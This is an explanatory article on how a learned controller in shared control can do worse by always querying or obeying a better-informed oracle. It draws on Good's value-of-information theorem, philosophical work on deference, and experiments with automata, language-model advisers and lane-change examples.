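# Over-reliance on an expert oracle in shared control: when asking a better-informed overseer makes the joint system worse

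## Shared control, oracles and what counts as doing worse

In shared control, a learned system and a human or other agent jointly determine what is done. Surgical robots, semi-autonomous cars and brain-computer interfaces all combine a person's commands with a machine's own actions. The learned system can often ask for help from its human partner, an outside expert or a stronger program. It over-relies on that help when it asks so often, or follows the answers so readily, that the joint system does worse, even though the source is better informed than the learned system.

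Over-reliance here is a fault of the learned system, which depends too much on an expert, and it can arise with no person involved. The term more often refers to people who trust AI too much. A separate literature covers that problem; *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), for instance, looks at whether people keep accepting an AI's advice when the AI sometimes declines to give any. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models multiple-choice questions and the option of consulting an expert. At the highest score penalty for consulting, even a correct expert answer scored lower than the model's own wrong answer. The models still consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials, depending on the model.

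Researchers have never agreed on a definition of shared control, a problem Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) complained about in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*. They define it as a human and a robot acting together on a changing task that either could carry out alone under ideal circumstances. The survey *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) treats "shared autonomy" as another name for the same thing and focuses on arbitration, the rule that blends the two parties' inputs or switches between them. In a looser sense, shared control means that two parties jointly determine what is done. This includes a language model that can consult a stronger model while working through a task, and much of the recent evidence comes from such systems.

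### A car that can block a lane change

Avraham and Mirsky (2024) give a simple case in *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries*. A driver wants to change lanes, and the car can prevent it if another vehicle is in the way. The driver chooses *change* or *stay*, and the car's software chooses *allow* or *restrict*. If the software allows, the car does what the driver chose; otherwise it stays in its lane. The car therefore changes lanes only when the driver chooses *change* and the software chooses *allow*. The example is close to a real feature, blind spot intervention, which the US road-safety agency NHTSA decided to add to its assessments of new cars in its *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024).

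The software is the controller, the learned system that decides how to act and, once it has somebody to ask, whether to ask and what to do with the answer. The driver is its partner. Each follows a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. The controller has no access to the driver's policy, but it can watch what the driver does and try to predict the next move. Avraham and Mirsky call such a partner a black box.

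They model the pair as a two-agent Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of step-by-step choice. The joint state is $(s^C, s^E)$, where $s^C$ is the controller's part and $s^E$ is the black box's part, which the controller cannot see. Each agent picks an action, and a transition function maps the joint state and both actions to the next joint state. In the car, this function includes the rule that *restrict* overrides *change*. A reward function $R(s^C, s^E)$ assigns a number to each joint state.

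The driver and the controller share one reward, so the controller gets no credit for a *restrict* just because it was sensible given the sensor readings. If the driver was swerving around debris, restricting leads to a bad joint state and the score drops. Whether the controller chose well depends partly on what the driver was about to do. The controller doesn't know that, so the obvious remedy is to ask.

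### Oracles and overseers

An oracle is a source the controller can query for a recommended action. Formally, Avraham and Mirsky define it as a function from the joint state to a set of actions:

$$O: S^C \times S^E \to \mathcal{P}(A^C \cup A^E)$$

Here $A^C$ and $A^E$ are the actions open to the controller and to the black box, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the collection of all sets of these actions. The oracle's input is the whole joint state, so it can use the part the controller cannot see. Its output may be an action the controller cannot perform. For example, an oracle asked about the lane change might answer *change*, which is the driver's action, and the software must then work out whether that means *allow*. Avraham and Mirsky study both a "teacher" oracle, which knows the entire joint system and names the controller's best action over the whole task, and an "expert" oracle, which knows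 only the black box's part and names the best next action there.

The word suggests infallibility, and that is misleading. An oracle may be a human, a program or a stronger model, and it can be wrong. (Some authors also use the word for something else. In Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, the "oracle" is a near-optimal policy for deciding when to call the expert, which they obtain by training directly on the test conditions and use as a ceiling for other methods.)

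An overseer is an oracle that also has the authority to direct or stop the controller. A passenger who says "go now" is only an oracle, while a driving instructor with a second brake pedal is an overseer, because the learner can't override the brake. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, build this difference into their model. A robot can suggest an action without enforcing it, propose an action and wait for approval, or execute an action directly. Suggesting and proposing don't change the world by themselves. Someone evaluates the proposal first, and the action taken may differ from the one proposed.

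### Asking, receiving, relying and handing over

Querying means asking the oracle for an answer, and relying means acting on that answer. The two are easy to confuse with each other, and with receiving the answer or giving up control altogether.

Asking takes time, money or somebody's attention even before an answer arrives, and the controller may not use the answer it gets. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) built ARIA, a small learned program that decides when a cheap language model, partway through a task, should get guidance from a stronger one. The stronger model only advises; the cheap one keeps doing the work. On the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of the failures that remained under ARIA. Human checks confirmed that the working model had received relevant advice and not acted on it. This under-reliance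 is the opposite fault from over-reliance, and an experimenter who counted only queries would miss it.

Some experiments remove the distinction by design. When a model in the study by You and colleagues consults the expert, the expert's answer becomes the model's answer without the model reading or reconsidering it. This simplifies the arithmetic, but the results can't show whether the same models would have rejected a bad answer if given the chance.

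Handing control to an expert is a stronger form of reliance than asking it for one answer. Danesh and colleagues consider a novice and an expert who take turns controlling one body, either a robot or a character in a video game. At each step a coordination policy picks whose action the body will execute, so it has to decide when to yield control and also when to take it back, a choice that earlier systems for requesting help mostly left out. A controller might catch bad advice before acting on it, but when the expert is in control, its bad actions are carried out directly and the novice has to resume from the resulting state.

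### Three meanings of "better informed"

The case for asking an overseer rests on the overseer being better informed, and people mean at least three different things by that.

One way an oracle can be better informed than the controller is by seeing more of the state. A remote supervisor with a roadside camera may see a motorcycle that the car's sensors have missed. Facts that the oracle sees and the controller does not are called privileged information. A supervisor with privileged information may still miss things the car detects, such as a slipping wheel that no camera shows.

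Another is being right more often on average, and a third is being right about the decision at hand. These last two can differ. Suppose that over 100 decisions the oracle and the controller are both right on 75, only the oracle is right on 15, only the controller is right on 5, and both are wrong on 5. The oracle is right on 90 decisions and the controller on 80, so the oracle is better on average. Yet on 5 decisions, following the oracle turns a correct action into a wrong one. A controller that could identify those 5 and followed the oracle on the rest would be right on 95.

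You and colleagues made this gap measurable. Their models know the expert's average accuracy, $a$, and the researchers separately estimated each model's chance $c$ of answering the particular question correctly. A correct answer earns one point from either source, and consulting costs a fee $f$ plus a waiting cost $w$. A model that wants the highest expected score should consult only when

$$a - f - w > c.$$

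If consulting an expert carries no penalty and the expert is right 80% of the time, a model with a 95% chance of being right on a question should answer it alone, even if the model is much less accurate than the expert over the whole test. This rule treats the expert's average accuracy as its chance of being right on every question, but real experts have strong and weak subjects. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) instead learns from verified past answers to estimate, for each question, how likely each adviser is to be right and how likely the model is to be right unaided.

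"Right" is also ambiguous when a task has many steps. A recommendation can be correct for the next step but wrong for the whole task, or correct for the oracle's own part of the system but wrong for the pair.

### Two ways of doing worse

Always asking the oracle can do worse in two senses. In the more serious one, the joint system scores lower than the controller would with no oracle. In the milder one, always asking beats never asking but scores lower than asking only at chosen moments. The made-up numbers above are an example of the milder case, where always following the oracle scores 90, never following it scores 80, and following it at perfectly chosen moments scores 95.

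Feng and colleagues produced both in a single experiment. A language model, Qwen3-14B, answered questions with six other models as advisers. The questions came from six of the study's harder test sets, covering areas such as general knowledge, science and reasoning. The researchers replaced a growing share of the advisers' responses with fluent, on-topic ones whose final answers were wrong. The table gives the percentage of questions Qwen3-14B answered correctly.

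| Share of advice replaced | Never ask | Always ask | Ask selectively (BaRe-Mem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5 | 69.8 | 76.1 |
| 25% | 66.5 | 65.6 | 72.8 |
| 50% | 66.5 | 60.4 | 71.6 |
| 75% | 66.5 | 55.2 | 69.9 |
| 100% | 66.5 | 50.6 | 68.6 |

With no planted errors, always asking helped, but by less than asking selectively did. With every response replaced, always asking scored almost 16 points below working alone. Feng and colleagues write that always asking becomes worse than working alone once misleading advice exceeds 50%, but their figures show it already slightly behind at 25%. The selective system asked for advice on 90% of questions when there were no planted errors and on 21% when every response was replaced.

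Because these errors were planted, the experiment shows what bad advice can do but doesn't measure how often a controller will receive it. The selective system also gave less weight to advisers it rated as unreliable, so some of its lead came from how it used advice rather than when it asked. Feng and colleagues checked this with a version that kept the weighting but had to consult every time. On the harder questions, that version also eventually did worse than working alone, so the freedom not to ask accounted for some of the selective system's lead.

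To show that always asking is worse than never asking, an experiment needs a controller that learned without an oracle. Removing the oracle from a controller that trained with one isn't enough, because that controller may have learned to depend on the answers. Avraham and Mirsky include a suitable "No Oracle" baseline. They also test constant asking in two conditions, during training only and during both training and testing, because an oracle might harm learning, later performance, or both. In the experiments of *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent without advice learned a near-optimal policy for a simple version of the game *Kangaroo*, and adding imperfect expert advice could make the policy worse.

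To show that always asking is worse than asking selectively, an experiment also needs a third controller that asks about as often as the selective one but at random moments. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the selective controller did better because of good timing or merely because it asked less. Sowietzki and colleagues ran all three on SWE-bench Verified. The cheap model solved 18.0% of tasks alone, 28.0% with advice at random moments, 34.0% with advice at every opportunity and 48.0% with ARIA choosing the moments. Danesh and colleagues even found that calling the expert at random, with a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several of their 19 environments.

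Both comparisons also depend on what "always" means and what the score includes. In the main comparison by Sowietzki and colleagues, "always" stopped after four consultations per task, the same cap that ARIA had, so it used them all at the first four opportunities. When they raised the cap to ten, success rose by 20.7 points, which put it above ARIA, though at a higher cost and with nearly twice as many consultations. Always asking therefore solved fewer tasks than ARIA only when both had the same cap. A scoring rule can also settle the result in advance. Danesh and colleagues subtract a penalty for each step of expert control, and at the top of their range the penalty equals the expert's average reward per step. A controller that always yields then scores roughly zero, however well the expert plays.

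## The argument that asking can never hurt, and what it assumes

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a person who can get free information before making a decision should expect to do at least as well with it as without it. This is a strong case for asking in shared control, because a controller can't expect a lower score from asking if the oracle's answer is free. Ramsey had already proved, in a note he never published himself, that free information helps on average (*Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, 1990). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

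The proof is valid, so wherever constant asking does harm, at least one of its premises must be false.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a controller must choose an action $a$, and its score $U(a,s)$ also depends on a state $s$ that it doesn't know for certain. Before choosing, it can ask a question with several possible answers $e$. Good's theorem is the inequality

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid e)\,U(a,s)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s).$$

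On the left, the controller hears the answer, updates its probabilities, and picks the best action for that answer. The sum averages over the answers it might hear. On the right, the controller picks the one action with the best expected score given what it already believes.

To prove it, let $a^*$ be the best action without asking. Whatever the answer is, the controller can still choose $a^*$, so the best action after that answer has an expected score at least as high as that of $a^*$. Averaged over the answers, the left side is therefore at least the average score of $a^*$, which is the right side. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) gives the same reason, that an informed policy can always ignore its information. The left side is strictly larger if some possible answer would make another action better than $a^*$.

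Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with a bet on a horse, which wins or loses $1. The bettor can listen to a tipster first. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the tipster forecasts a win in half the races, and that the horse wins 80% of those races and 30% of the others. The horse wins 55% of races overall, so betting on every race without listening earns an average of 10 cents a race. Betting only when the tipster forecasts a win raises the average to 30 cents a race.

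If the tipster's record is reversed, the horse wins 30% of the time when he forecasts a win and 80% of the time when he forecasts a loss. A bettor who knows this bets only when the tipster forecasts a loss, and still earns an average of 30 cents a race. A bettor who follows the tipster's recommendations loses an average of 20 cents a race, and would have done better to ignore him. Good's theorem applies only to a bettor who weighs the forecast as evidence, so it doesn't rule out this loss.

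Good considered a single decision and evidence that the decision-maker learns for certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) has a proof for an agent that acts over many steps, where the value of an action is the best total the agent can still expect after taking it. So the theorem can still hold for a long task, but only if the agent judges each answer by its effect on the whole task. A controller that copies a recommended next step doesn't do that.

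### Where the premises can fail

The argument that asking can never hurt assumes that asking uses no time or other resources. It also assumes that the controller weighs the answer as evidence, correctly models how answers are produced, and can act on what it learns. Finally, it assumes that asking has no effect beyond informing the controller.

Ahmed and Salow use "free" to mean that asking takes no time and forfeits no opportunity, as well as costing no money. A car that waits two seconds for a remote supervisor may lose the gap in traffic it was asking about.

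The proof depends on the controller being able to hear the answer and still choose $a^*$, which a controller that always obeys cannot do. Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos, who traced failures of the theorem to faults in how people process information, including taking a signal at face value, forgetfulness and wishful thinking. A controller that always obeys has the first of these faults, because it acts on every answer without judging whether the answer is right.

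The need for a correct model is easy to overlook because Good's inequality holds under the controller's own probabilities, even if they are wrong. A bettor who wrongly thinks the reversed tipster is reliable expects to gain by listening, but loses 20 cents a race. To keep asking from lowering the actual score, the controller must be roughly right about when the oracle errs.

Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger failure of this kind. An observer looks at a clock with one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, and can read it only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she gives "even" a probability of 67%. Somebody offers her two bets at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the position is even and the other paying $1 if it is odd. Wherever the hand is, she buys the losing bet after looking. If she had not looked,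 she would have bought neither. Good assumed that each possible answer rules out all the others, but here the answers overlap.

An obvious reply is that she should know what she has just seen, and could work out that the hand is at the middle of the three positions. Ahmed and Salow answer that human perception may not work that way, and that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on whether it does. The case is less troubling for a machine, because a designer who knows how a sensor blurs its readings can program the controller to bet on the middle position and win 40 cents every time.

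Ahmed and Salow draw a more general lesson, that learning an answer is worthwhile only as a way of making one's action depend on it. Advice to *change* lanes is therefore useful to the car's software only because the software can *allow* the change. If it couldn't, the advice would be useless, but it would do no harm, since the controller could fall back on $a^*$. Harm comes from carrying out only part of a plan, such as pulling out to overtake without being able to finish.

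Asking can also change the situation itself. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who can look up who the villain is but spoils the novel by doing so. In a less obvious case, a psychologist works out which of two boxes a person would take unprompted and puts $1 in it. An onlooker who saw this offers the person a note naming the box, which is 90% likely to be right. Without the note, the person is certain to get the dollar. With it, the person takes the box it names and gets 90 cents on average. The note makes the person worse off because the psychologist had already placed the dollar according to what the person would do without advice. A driver who has learned to allow for a car's late braking is in a similar position to the psychologist if the car starts taking advice and brakes early.

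Defenders of the theorem usually reply that these aren't real exceptions because each one hides a cost of learning, a response Wheeler reports as part of Bayesian lore. This saves the theorem, but if "free" rules out every way in which asking could make things worse, nobody can tell that a query is free until they have examined the particular oracle, task and partner.

### Obeying an oracle that is usually better

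Take a controller that faces two kinds of state. In 80% of them, the common kind, it is right 60% of the time and the oracle 95%. In the other 20%, the rare kind, the controller is right 90% of the time and the oracle only 10%. Answers are free and each correct decision earns one point. Never asking scores

$$0.8 \times 0.60 + 0.2 \times 0.90 = 66\%,$$

and always obeying scores

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 78\%.$$

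A controller that can tell the two kinds apart and obeys only in the common one scores $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.90 = 94\%$. Always obeying is clearly better than working alone, but it scores 16 points lower than this controller.

Suppose the controller is now trained until it is right 85% of the time in the common states, while the oracle is unchanged. The oracle is still better in 80% of states, but never asking now scores 86%, which is 8 points higher than always obeying. The two policies score the same when the controller is right 75% of the time in the common states.

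| Percentage of decisions right | Controller at 60% in common states | Controller at 85% in common states |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 66 | 86 |
| Always obey | 78 | 78 |
| Always ask, weigh the answer, can't tell the kinds apart | 78 | 86 |
| Obey only in common states | 94 | 94 |

The third row illustrates Good's theorem. The row's figures assume that there are only two possible actions and that, within each kind of state, the controller's errors are independent of the oracle's. This controller can't tell which kind of state it is in, but it knows how often each party is right when the two disagree. At 60%, the oracle is right in most disagreements (about 31 of every 100 decisions, against 19 for the controller), so the controller follows it. At 85%, the oracle is right in about 12 and the controller in 20, so the controller keeps its own answer. Asking then no longer helps, but it does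 no harm. The harm in the second column comes from obeying the oracle.

A controller that always obeys is right exactly when the oracle is, so its score is the oracle's average accuracy. A controller that never asks scores its own average accuracy. In a one-shot choice where asking carries no penalty, always obeying an oracle with the higher average accuracy therefore can't be worse than never asking, no matter how badly the oracle does in some states. Obeying hurt in the second column because the controller averaged 86% and the oracle only 78%. An oracle can be better than the controller in most states and still be less accurate on average, in which case always obeying it is worse than never asking.

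An oracle with higher average accuracy can make things worse only if something in that set-up changes. One possible change is a fee for answers. With the controller at 60% accuracy, a fee worth more than 12 points per decision outweighs the gain from obeying.

Or the stakes might be uneven. Suppose decisions in the rare states count double, perhaps because those are the emergencies. Over 100 decisions, the controller alone now earns 84 points and the obedient controller earns 80, although the oracle is still right more often. The controller alone scores higher whenever a rare decision is worth more than 1.75 times a common one.

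In a task with many steps, obeying the oracle can also change which states the controller reaches. Suppose obeying leads it into the rare kind of state 35% of the time, instead of 20% when it never asks. Obeying then scores about 65%, just below the 66% of a controller that never asks. Testing the oracle only on the states that the controller reaches on its own can't reveal this.

Finally, the accuracy figure may describe the oracle's part of the system rather than the pair. This difference matters in Avraham and Mirsky's experiment, where always asking the expert doubled the failures.

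### When an expert deserves the decision

Philosophers have studied the closely related problem of when someone should adopt an expert's opinion in place of their own. Ned Hall, in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), distinguished an expert who has more data from an expert who is better at judging given data. The remote supervisor with a roadside camera is the first kind, and a stronger program that reads the same sensor log as the controller is the second. The car needs the advice the supervisor would give if she also had the car's readings. The stronger program depends on the log it receives, so the controller has to pass on everything relevant before the program's better judgment can help.

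Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, argues that weighing every expert answer as evidence asks too much of real agents. A layperson would need, in advance, a probability for every report that every expert might make on every subject, including subjects the layperson has never heard of. The conclusion would also depend on the layperson's own uninformed starting opinion. Adopting the expert's probability is far easier, but it treats the expert as calibrated, meaning that the events she rates at 30% happen 30% of the time. Roussos admits that real experts aren't perfectly calibrated, and defends the shortcut on the ground that we don't know in which direction they err. This defence is reasonable for someone who doesn't know a weather app's track record, but weaker for a controller that has consulted the same oracle a thousand times and has a record of its mistakes.

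Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, turn the question into one about decisions. To defer to an expert, on their account, is to prefer that the expert make any decision on your behalf, as if you had given her power of attorney. They call this condition Value, and it compares exactly the two policies at issue here, always obeying and never asking. (The off-switch game, a model of when a machine should let a person switch it off, makes a similar comparison.)

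Dorst and colleagues needed a new account of deference because the usual rule, "adopt the expert's probabilities once you learn them", fails when the expert isn't sure that she is the expert. A popular repair is to adopt the probabilities she would have if someone told her that she was. They show that the repaired rule permits deferring to experts nobody should follow. In their example, the person deciding thinks two possibilities, $a$ and $b$, are equally likely. The expert gives whichever one is true a probability of only 20%. The repaired rule counts this person as deferring to her. Yet on a bet that wins or loses one unit, letting the expert decide loses a unit every time, while choosing either possibility without her breaks even on average.

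A different expert might give $a$ a probability of 90% when $a$ is true and $b$ a probability of 80% when $b$ is true. She is still uncertain, but she favors the true one in both cases, so anyone undecided should let her choose.

Dorst and colleagues then prove that Value is equivalent to a condition on opinions that they call Total Trust. Write $X$ for any quantity, such as the payoff of an action, and $t$ for any threshold. You totally trust an expert if, on learning that her estimate of $X$ is at least $t$, your own estimate would also be at least $t$:

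$$E_{\text{you}}\big(X \mid E_{\text{expert}}(X) \ge t\big) \ge t.$$

Trusting an expert on individual claims, such as "the lane is clear", isn't enough to justify trusting her decisions when gains and losses differ in size. In one example, a person trusts an expert on every claim about which of three states is the true one, even assuming some other claim is true. The person gives the states probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, and a bet pays 29, −3 and −13 in those states, respectively. By the person's own probabilities, the bet loses 0.26 on average. But whatever opinion the expert might hold, she would value the bet at 0.3 or more, so she always takes it.

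Total Trust is a much stronger guarantee than average accuracy because it protects an obedient controller whatever the stakes. The oracle in the worked example does not meet this standard, since doubling the stakes in the rare states made obeying the worse choice. Few real oracles would meet it on every question. Dorst and colleagues remark that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. For deference limited to a particular question, they proved that anyone willing to let an expert make the decisions on that question also totally trusts the expert on it, and they conjectured the converse.

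A controller can do better by always obeying an overseer than by having no help, and still do worse than if it heard the overseer's advice and then decided for itself. *Local Trust*, a post on the same theory, describes Alice, a somewhat overconfident forecaster. When she gives rain a 75% chance, the listener's best estimate is 70%. The listener would do better to let her decide than to decide without her, whatever the payoffs, and would do better still to hear her forecast and then decide using the 70% estimate.

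### When others react to what the controller knows

Good's decision-maker faces nature, whose state doesn't depend on what anyone knows, but the behavior of a partner or rival might. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the independence of states from acts among the theorem's requirements and notes that it can fail in games, where extra information can then lower a player's expected score.

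The standard example is a game in which moving first is an advantage. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) shows that the second player in such a game is worse off for seeing the first player's move. Suppose two cars reach the end of a lane. If one goes and the other yields, the one that goes scores 3 and the other scores 1. If both yield, they score 2 each, and if both go, they crash and score −10 each. When the second driver can see what the first has done, the first goes, and the second's best response is to yield and score 1. When the second driver can't see, and the first knows this, going risks a crash. If both then follow the same best strategy, each goes one time in twelve and scores about 1.9 on average.

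The second driver could look and then act as though she hadn't. But that works only if the first driver believes she will do it, and once he has gone, she is better off yielding. Ignoring information protects a decision-maker who acts alone, but in a game the other player responds to the fact that she has it.

People seem to understand this. In the laboratory experiments of *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, paired players could learn for free which of two games they were about to play, and before play began each was told whether the other had chosen to learn. The players recognised that openly declining the information could change what the other player did.

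Extra knowledge can also leave a player less sure of what the opponent will do. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, studied games in which the player who knows more about the underlying facts can earn less for this reason. According to Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, information can help everybody, only the player who receives it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody.

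Partners in shared control usually want the same thing, which removes much of the danger. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1999), in *A Class of Games with Positive Value of Information*, proved that information has positive value in games where, once the players have it, a single outcome is best for all of them. A controller and a driver who share one reward are in such a game. But the proof compares equilibria, in which each player already responds as well as possible to the other. A driver may keep to fixed habits despite the new information, or relax too much because the car now has a lookout. Either way, the pair can miss the better outcome the information made possible.

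## An experiment in which always asking the expert doubled the failures

Asking can do harm even when the partner isn't a rival and doesn't react to what the controller knows. Avraham and Mirsky built such a case, in which the controller and its partner have the same goal, the score includes no penalty for asking, and the oracle makes no mistakes about its own part of the system. In one test, a controller that always asked this oracle and followed its answers failed on 99.0% of its steps, compared with 48.8% for a controller that never had an oracle.

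### Two machines that have to agree

The model is the one behind the lane-change example, with a visible half of the joint state, $s^C$, and a hidden half, $s^E$. An "operation protocol" determines how the two parties' chosen actions combine. The car follows a restriction protocol. If $a(s)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$, then

$$T(s^C, s^E, \textit{restrict}, a^E) = \big(\textit{restrict}(s^C),\ \textit{stay}(s^E)\big).$$

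The driver's choice $a^E$ doesn't appear on the right, because *restrict* overrides it.

The experiment that produced the 99% figure uses an agreement protocol instead. Here the controller and the black box are both automata, simple machines with a fixed set of states and a list of the actions possible in each one. The controller's automaton is visible to the learning program and the black box's is not. Write $en(s^E)$ for the actions the black box can perform in its current state. Then

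$$T(s^C, s^E, a^C, a^E) = \begin{cases} \big(a^C(s^C),\ a^C(s^E)\big) & \text{if } a^C \in en(s^E) \\ \big(s^C,\ a^E(s^E)\big) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the black box can perform the action the controller chose, both perform it and the step succeeds. If it can't, the step fails, the controller stays where it is, and the black box makes its own move. (In their prose, Avraham and Mirsky describe success as both parties choosing the same action, which is slightly stricter than their formula.) A failed step therefore still changes the hidden half of the system, so failing on purpose can sometimes be useful.

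The goal is to fail as rarely as possible. The controller's learning program is a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. Iosti, Peled and colleagues (2020) designed the program in *Synthesizing Control for a System with Black Box Environment* for cases where the controller can't see its partner's state and has only a limited view of the history to go by. At each step the network gives every action a probability, and the controller picks an action using these probabilities. The network then learns from whether the joint system accepted the action.

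### What the two oracles are asked

Both oracles are programs. The teacher's answer is

$$O_{Teacher}(s^C, s^E) = \Big\{\arg\max_{a \in A^C} G(s^C, a)\Big\},$$

where $G(s^C, a)$ is the best total return that can still follow if the controller takes action $a$. The expert's answer is

$$O_{Expert}(s^C, s^E) = \Big\{\arg\max_{a \in A^E} R(s^E, a)\Big\},$$

where $R(s^E, a)$ is the black box's immediate reward for action $a$. The expert chooses among the black box's actions, not the controller's, and it looks one step ahead. Nothing in its formula depends on where the controller is or what happens later.

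A step succeeds when the controller's move matches the black box's, so an expert that names the black box's best next move seems to give the controller the advice it needs. The expert is also better informed than the controller, since it knows the half of the system that the controller can't see.

When the controller asks the oracle, it must take the answer as its action, so asking always means relying on the oracle. The controller can't weigh the answer as evidence in the way Good's theorem requires.

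### Failing once on purpose

Avraham and Mirsky tested three automata, Cases, Strategy and Combination Lock, from *Control Synthesis Through Deep Learning* (Peled, Iosti and Bensalem, 2019). They chose these automata because delayed or rare rewards make them hard to learn. Asking the expert increased failures in Strategy, which has a state where the controller must fail once to minimize the pair's total failures.

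A pair of made-up machines shows how that can happen. They are simpler than the real Strategy automaton but share this feature.

| Machine | State | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | $c_0$ (start) | *a* leads to $c_1$; *b* leads to $c_2$ |
| Controller | $c_1$ | *a* leads back to $c_1$ |
| Controller | $c_2$ | *b* leads back to $c_2$ |
| Black box | $e_0$ (start) | *a* leads to $e_1$ |
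| Black box | $e_1$ | *b* leads back to $e_1$ |

At the start, the black box can only do *a*, so the expert names *a*. The controller does *a* as well, and the step succeeds. But now the controller is in $c_1$, where it can only do *a*, and the black box is in $e_1$, where it can only do *b*. Their actions can never match again, so over 100 steps the pair succeeds once and fails 99 times.

The teacher names *b* at the start. The black box can't do *b* yet, so the step fails. The controller stays in $c_0$ while the black box moves on to $e_1$ by itself. The controller then does *b* again, which the black box can now match, and every later step succeeds, so the pair fails once in 100 steps.

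Half the time, a controller that picks at random does *a* first and is then stuck. The other half of the time, it fails about twice on average and then stops failing. It therefore fails on about 50% of steps overall.

In this example the expert always names the black box's next move correctly, so a check of its accuracy would find no errors. Its advice is bad for the pair only in the first joint state, and would be fine if the controller asked one step later. But the first step determines all the later ones. After that step, the expert keeps correctly naming *b*, which doesn't help because the controller can no longer do *b*.

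### The failure rates

This table gives the percentage of steps that failed in the real automata, averaged over five runs.

| Automaton and oracle | No oracle | Random actions | Always ask, in training only | Always ask, in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy, expert | 48.8 | 49.9 | 54.7 | 99.0 |
| Strategy, teacher | 47.1 | 48.3 | 53.3 | 1.0 |
| Combination Lock, expert | 98.5 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 86.5 |
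| Combination Lock, teacher | 98.3 | 86.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Cases, expert | 0.8 | 50.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cases, teacher | 0.8 | 50.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Five runs would be too few to establish a small difference, but the main difference in Strategy is large. All five runs with the expert came out at 99.0%, and all five with the teacher at 1.0%. One would expect this lack of variation if the oracle makes every decision, since what the network has learned then has no effect. The columns without an oracle give a rough idea of the noise, because their expert and teacher rows are repeats of the same condition. In Strategy, those rows differ by less than two points.

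Avraham and Mirsky treat the random controller and the controller without an oracle as lower bounds on performance. With the expert in Strategy, the pair did far worse than either, even though the controller was copying a source that knew the hidden half of the system.

In the training-only column, a controller that always asked the expert in training but acted alone in the test failed on 54.7% of steps. That is slightly worse than having no oracle, but the gap is within the spread between runs. The large loss appears only when the controller keeps asking during the test, so it comes from acting on the expert's answers rather than from bad habits learned from them in training.

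### An expert that can't see the trap

In Combination Lock, the controller has to perform the right sequence of actions, and at one point the black box will accept either of two actions. One lets the pair continue, while the other leads to a "sink", a state from which the pair can't recover. The teacher steers the controller through with *a*, *b*, *a*, and the failures disappear. The expert looks only at the next step, where both actions are acceptable, so it has no basis for choosing the safe one. With the expert, the failure rate is about 86%, close to the random rate.

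That figure is consistent with random guessing if getting through the lock took three two-way choices and any wrong choice led to the sink. Guessing would then succeed one time in eight. A run that ends in the sink fails on about 98.5% of steps, so guessing would fail on about 86.2% of steps on average. If the lock did work this way, the expert's advice about it was no better than chance.

Yet the controller without an oracle did even worse, failing on 98.5% of steps. Presumably it learned to take the tempting action every time, while a random controller sometimes gets through by luck. Compared with having no oracle, always asking the expert in Combination Lock reduced failures by 12 points. The expert therefore offered little help there, but it did harm only in Strategy.

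Cases was meant to be hard for another reason. Early on, the black box makes a random choice that the controller can't see, and the controller is bound to fail at that step. Later, the controller must pick a path that fits the choice. Because the choice is random each time, the controller can't learn from answers collected in training which path to take in the test. Avraham and Mirsky expected a success rate above 50% to be difficult to reach. But every controller except the random one failed on only about 1% of steps, with one other exception. One of the query rules discussed below averaged 2.6%, and its results varied widely between runs. Perhaps the network could try a path, see whether it worked, and switch. A controller that fails on only 0.8% of steps without an oracle has almost no room to improve with one, so the Cases results are weak evidence about either oracle.

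### When help in training carries over

In Combination Lock, a controller that asked the teacher constantly during training learned to manage alone. It failed on only 0.2% of steps when tested with nobody to ask.

In Strategy, a controller that always asked the teacher in training failed on 53.3% of steps when tested alone, compared with 47.1% for one that never had a teacher. The teacher's advice was always right, and following it in the test cut failures to 1.0%, but the network hadn't learned to reproduce it. Avraham and Mirsky write that the teacher improved accuracy in Strategy under both conditions, but their table shows an improvement only when the controller could still ask in the test.

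The likely explanation is that the network learns from whether the joint system accepts each action. In Combination Lock, the system accepts every action the teacher recommends, so the feedback and the advice agree. In Strategy, the teacher's most important recommendation is to fail. When the controller follows it, the system rejects the action and the network gets feedback that the action was bad, so it can't easily learn that this failure was worth it.

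If this is right, constant good advice can leave a controller dependent on it. A pair that fails on 1% of steps with the teacher present goes back to failing on about half of them when the teacher leaves. Someone who looked only at the assisted score would have no warning.
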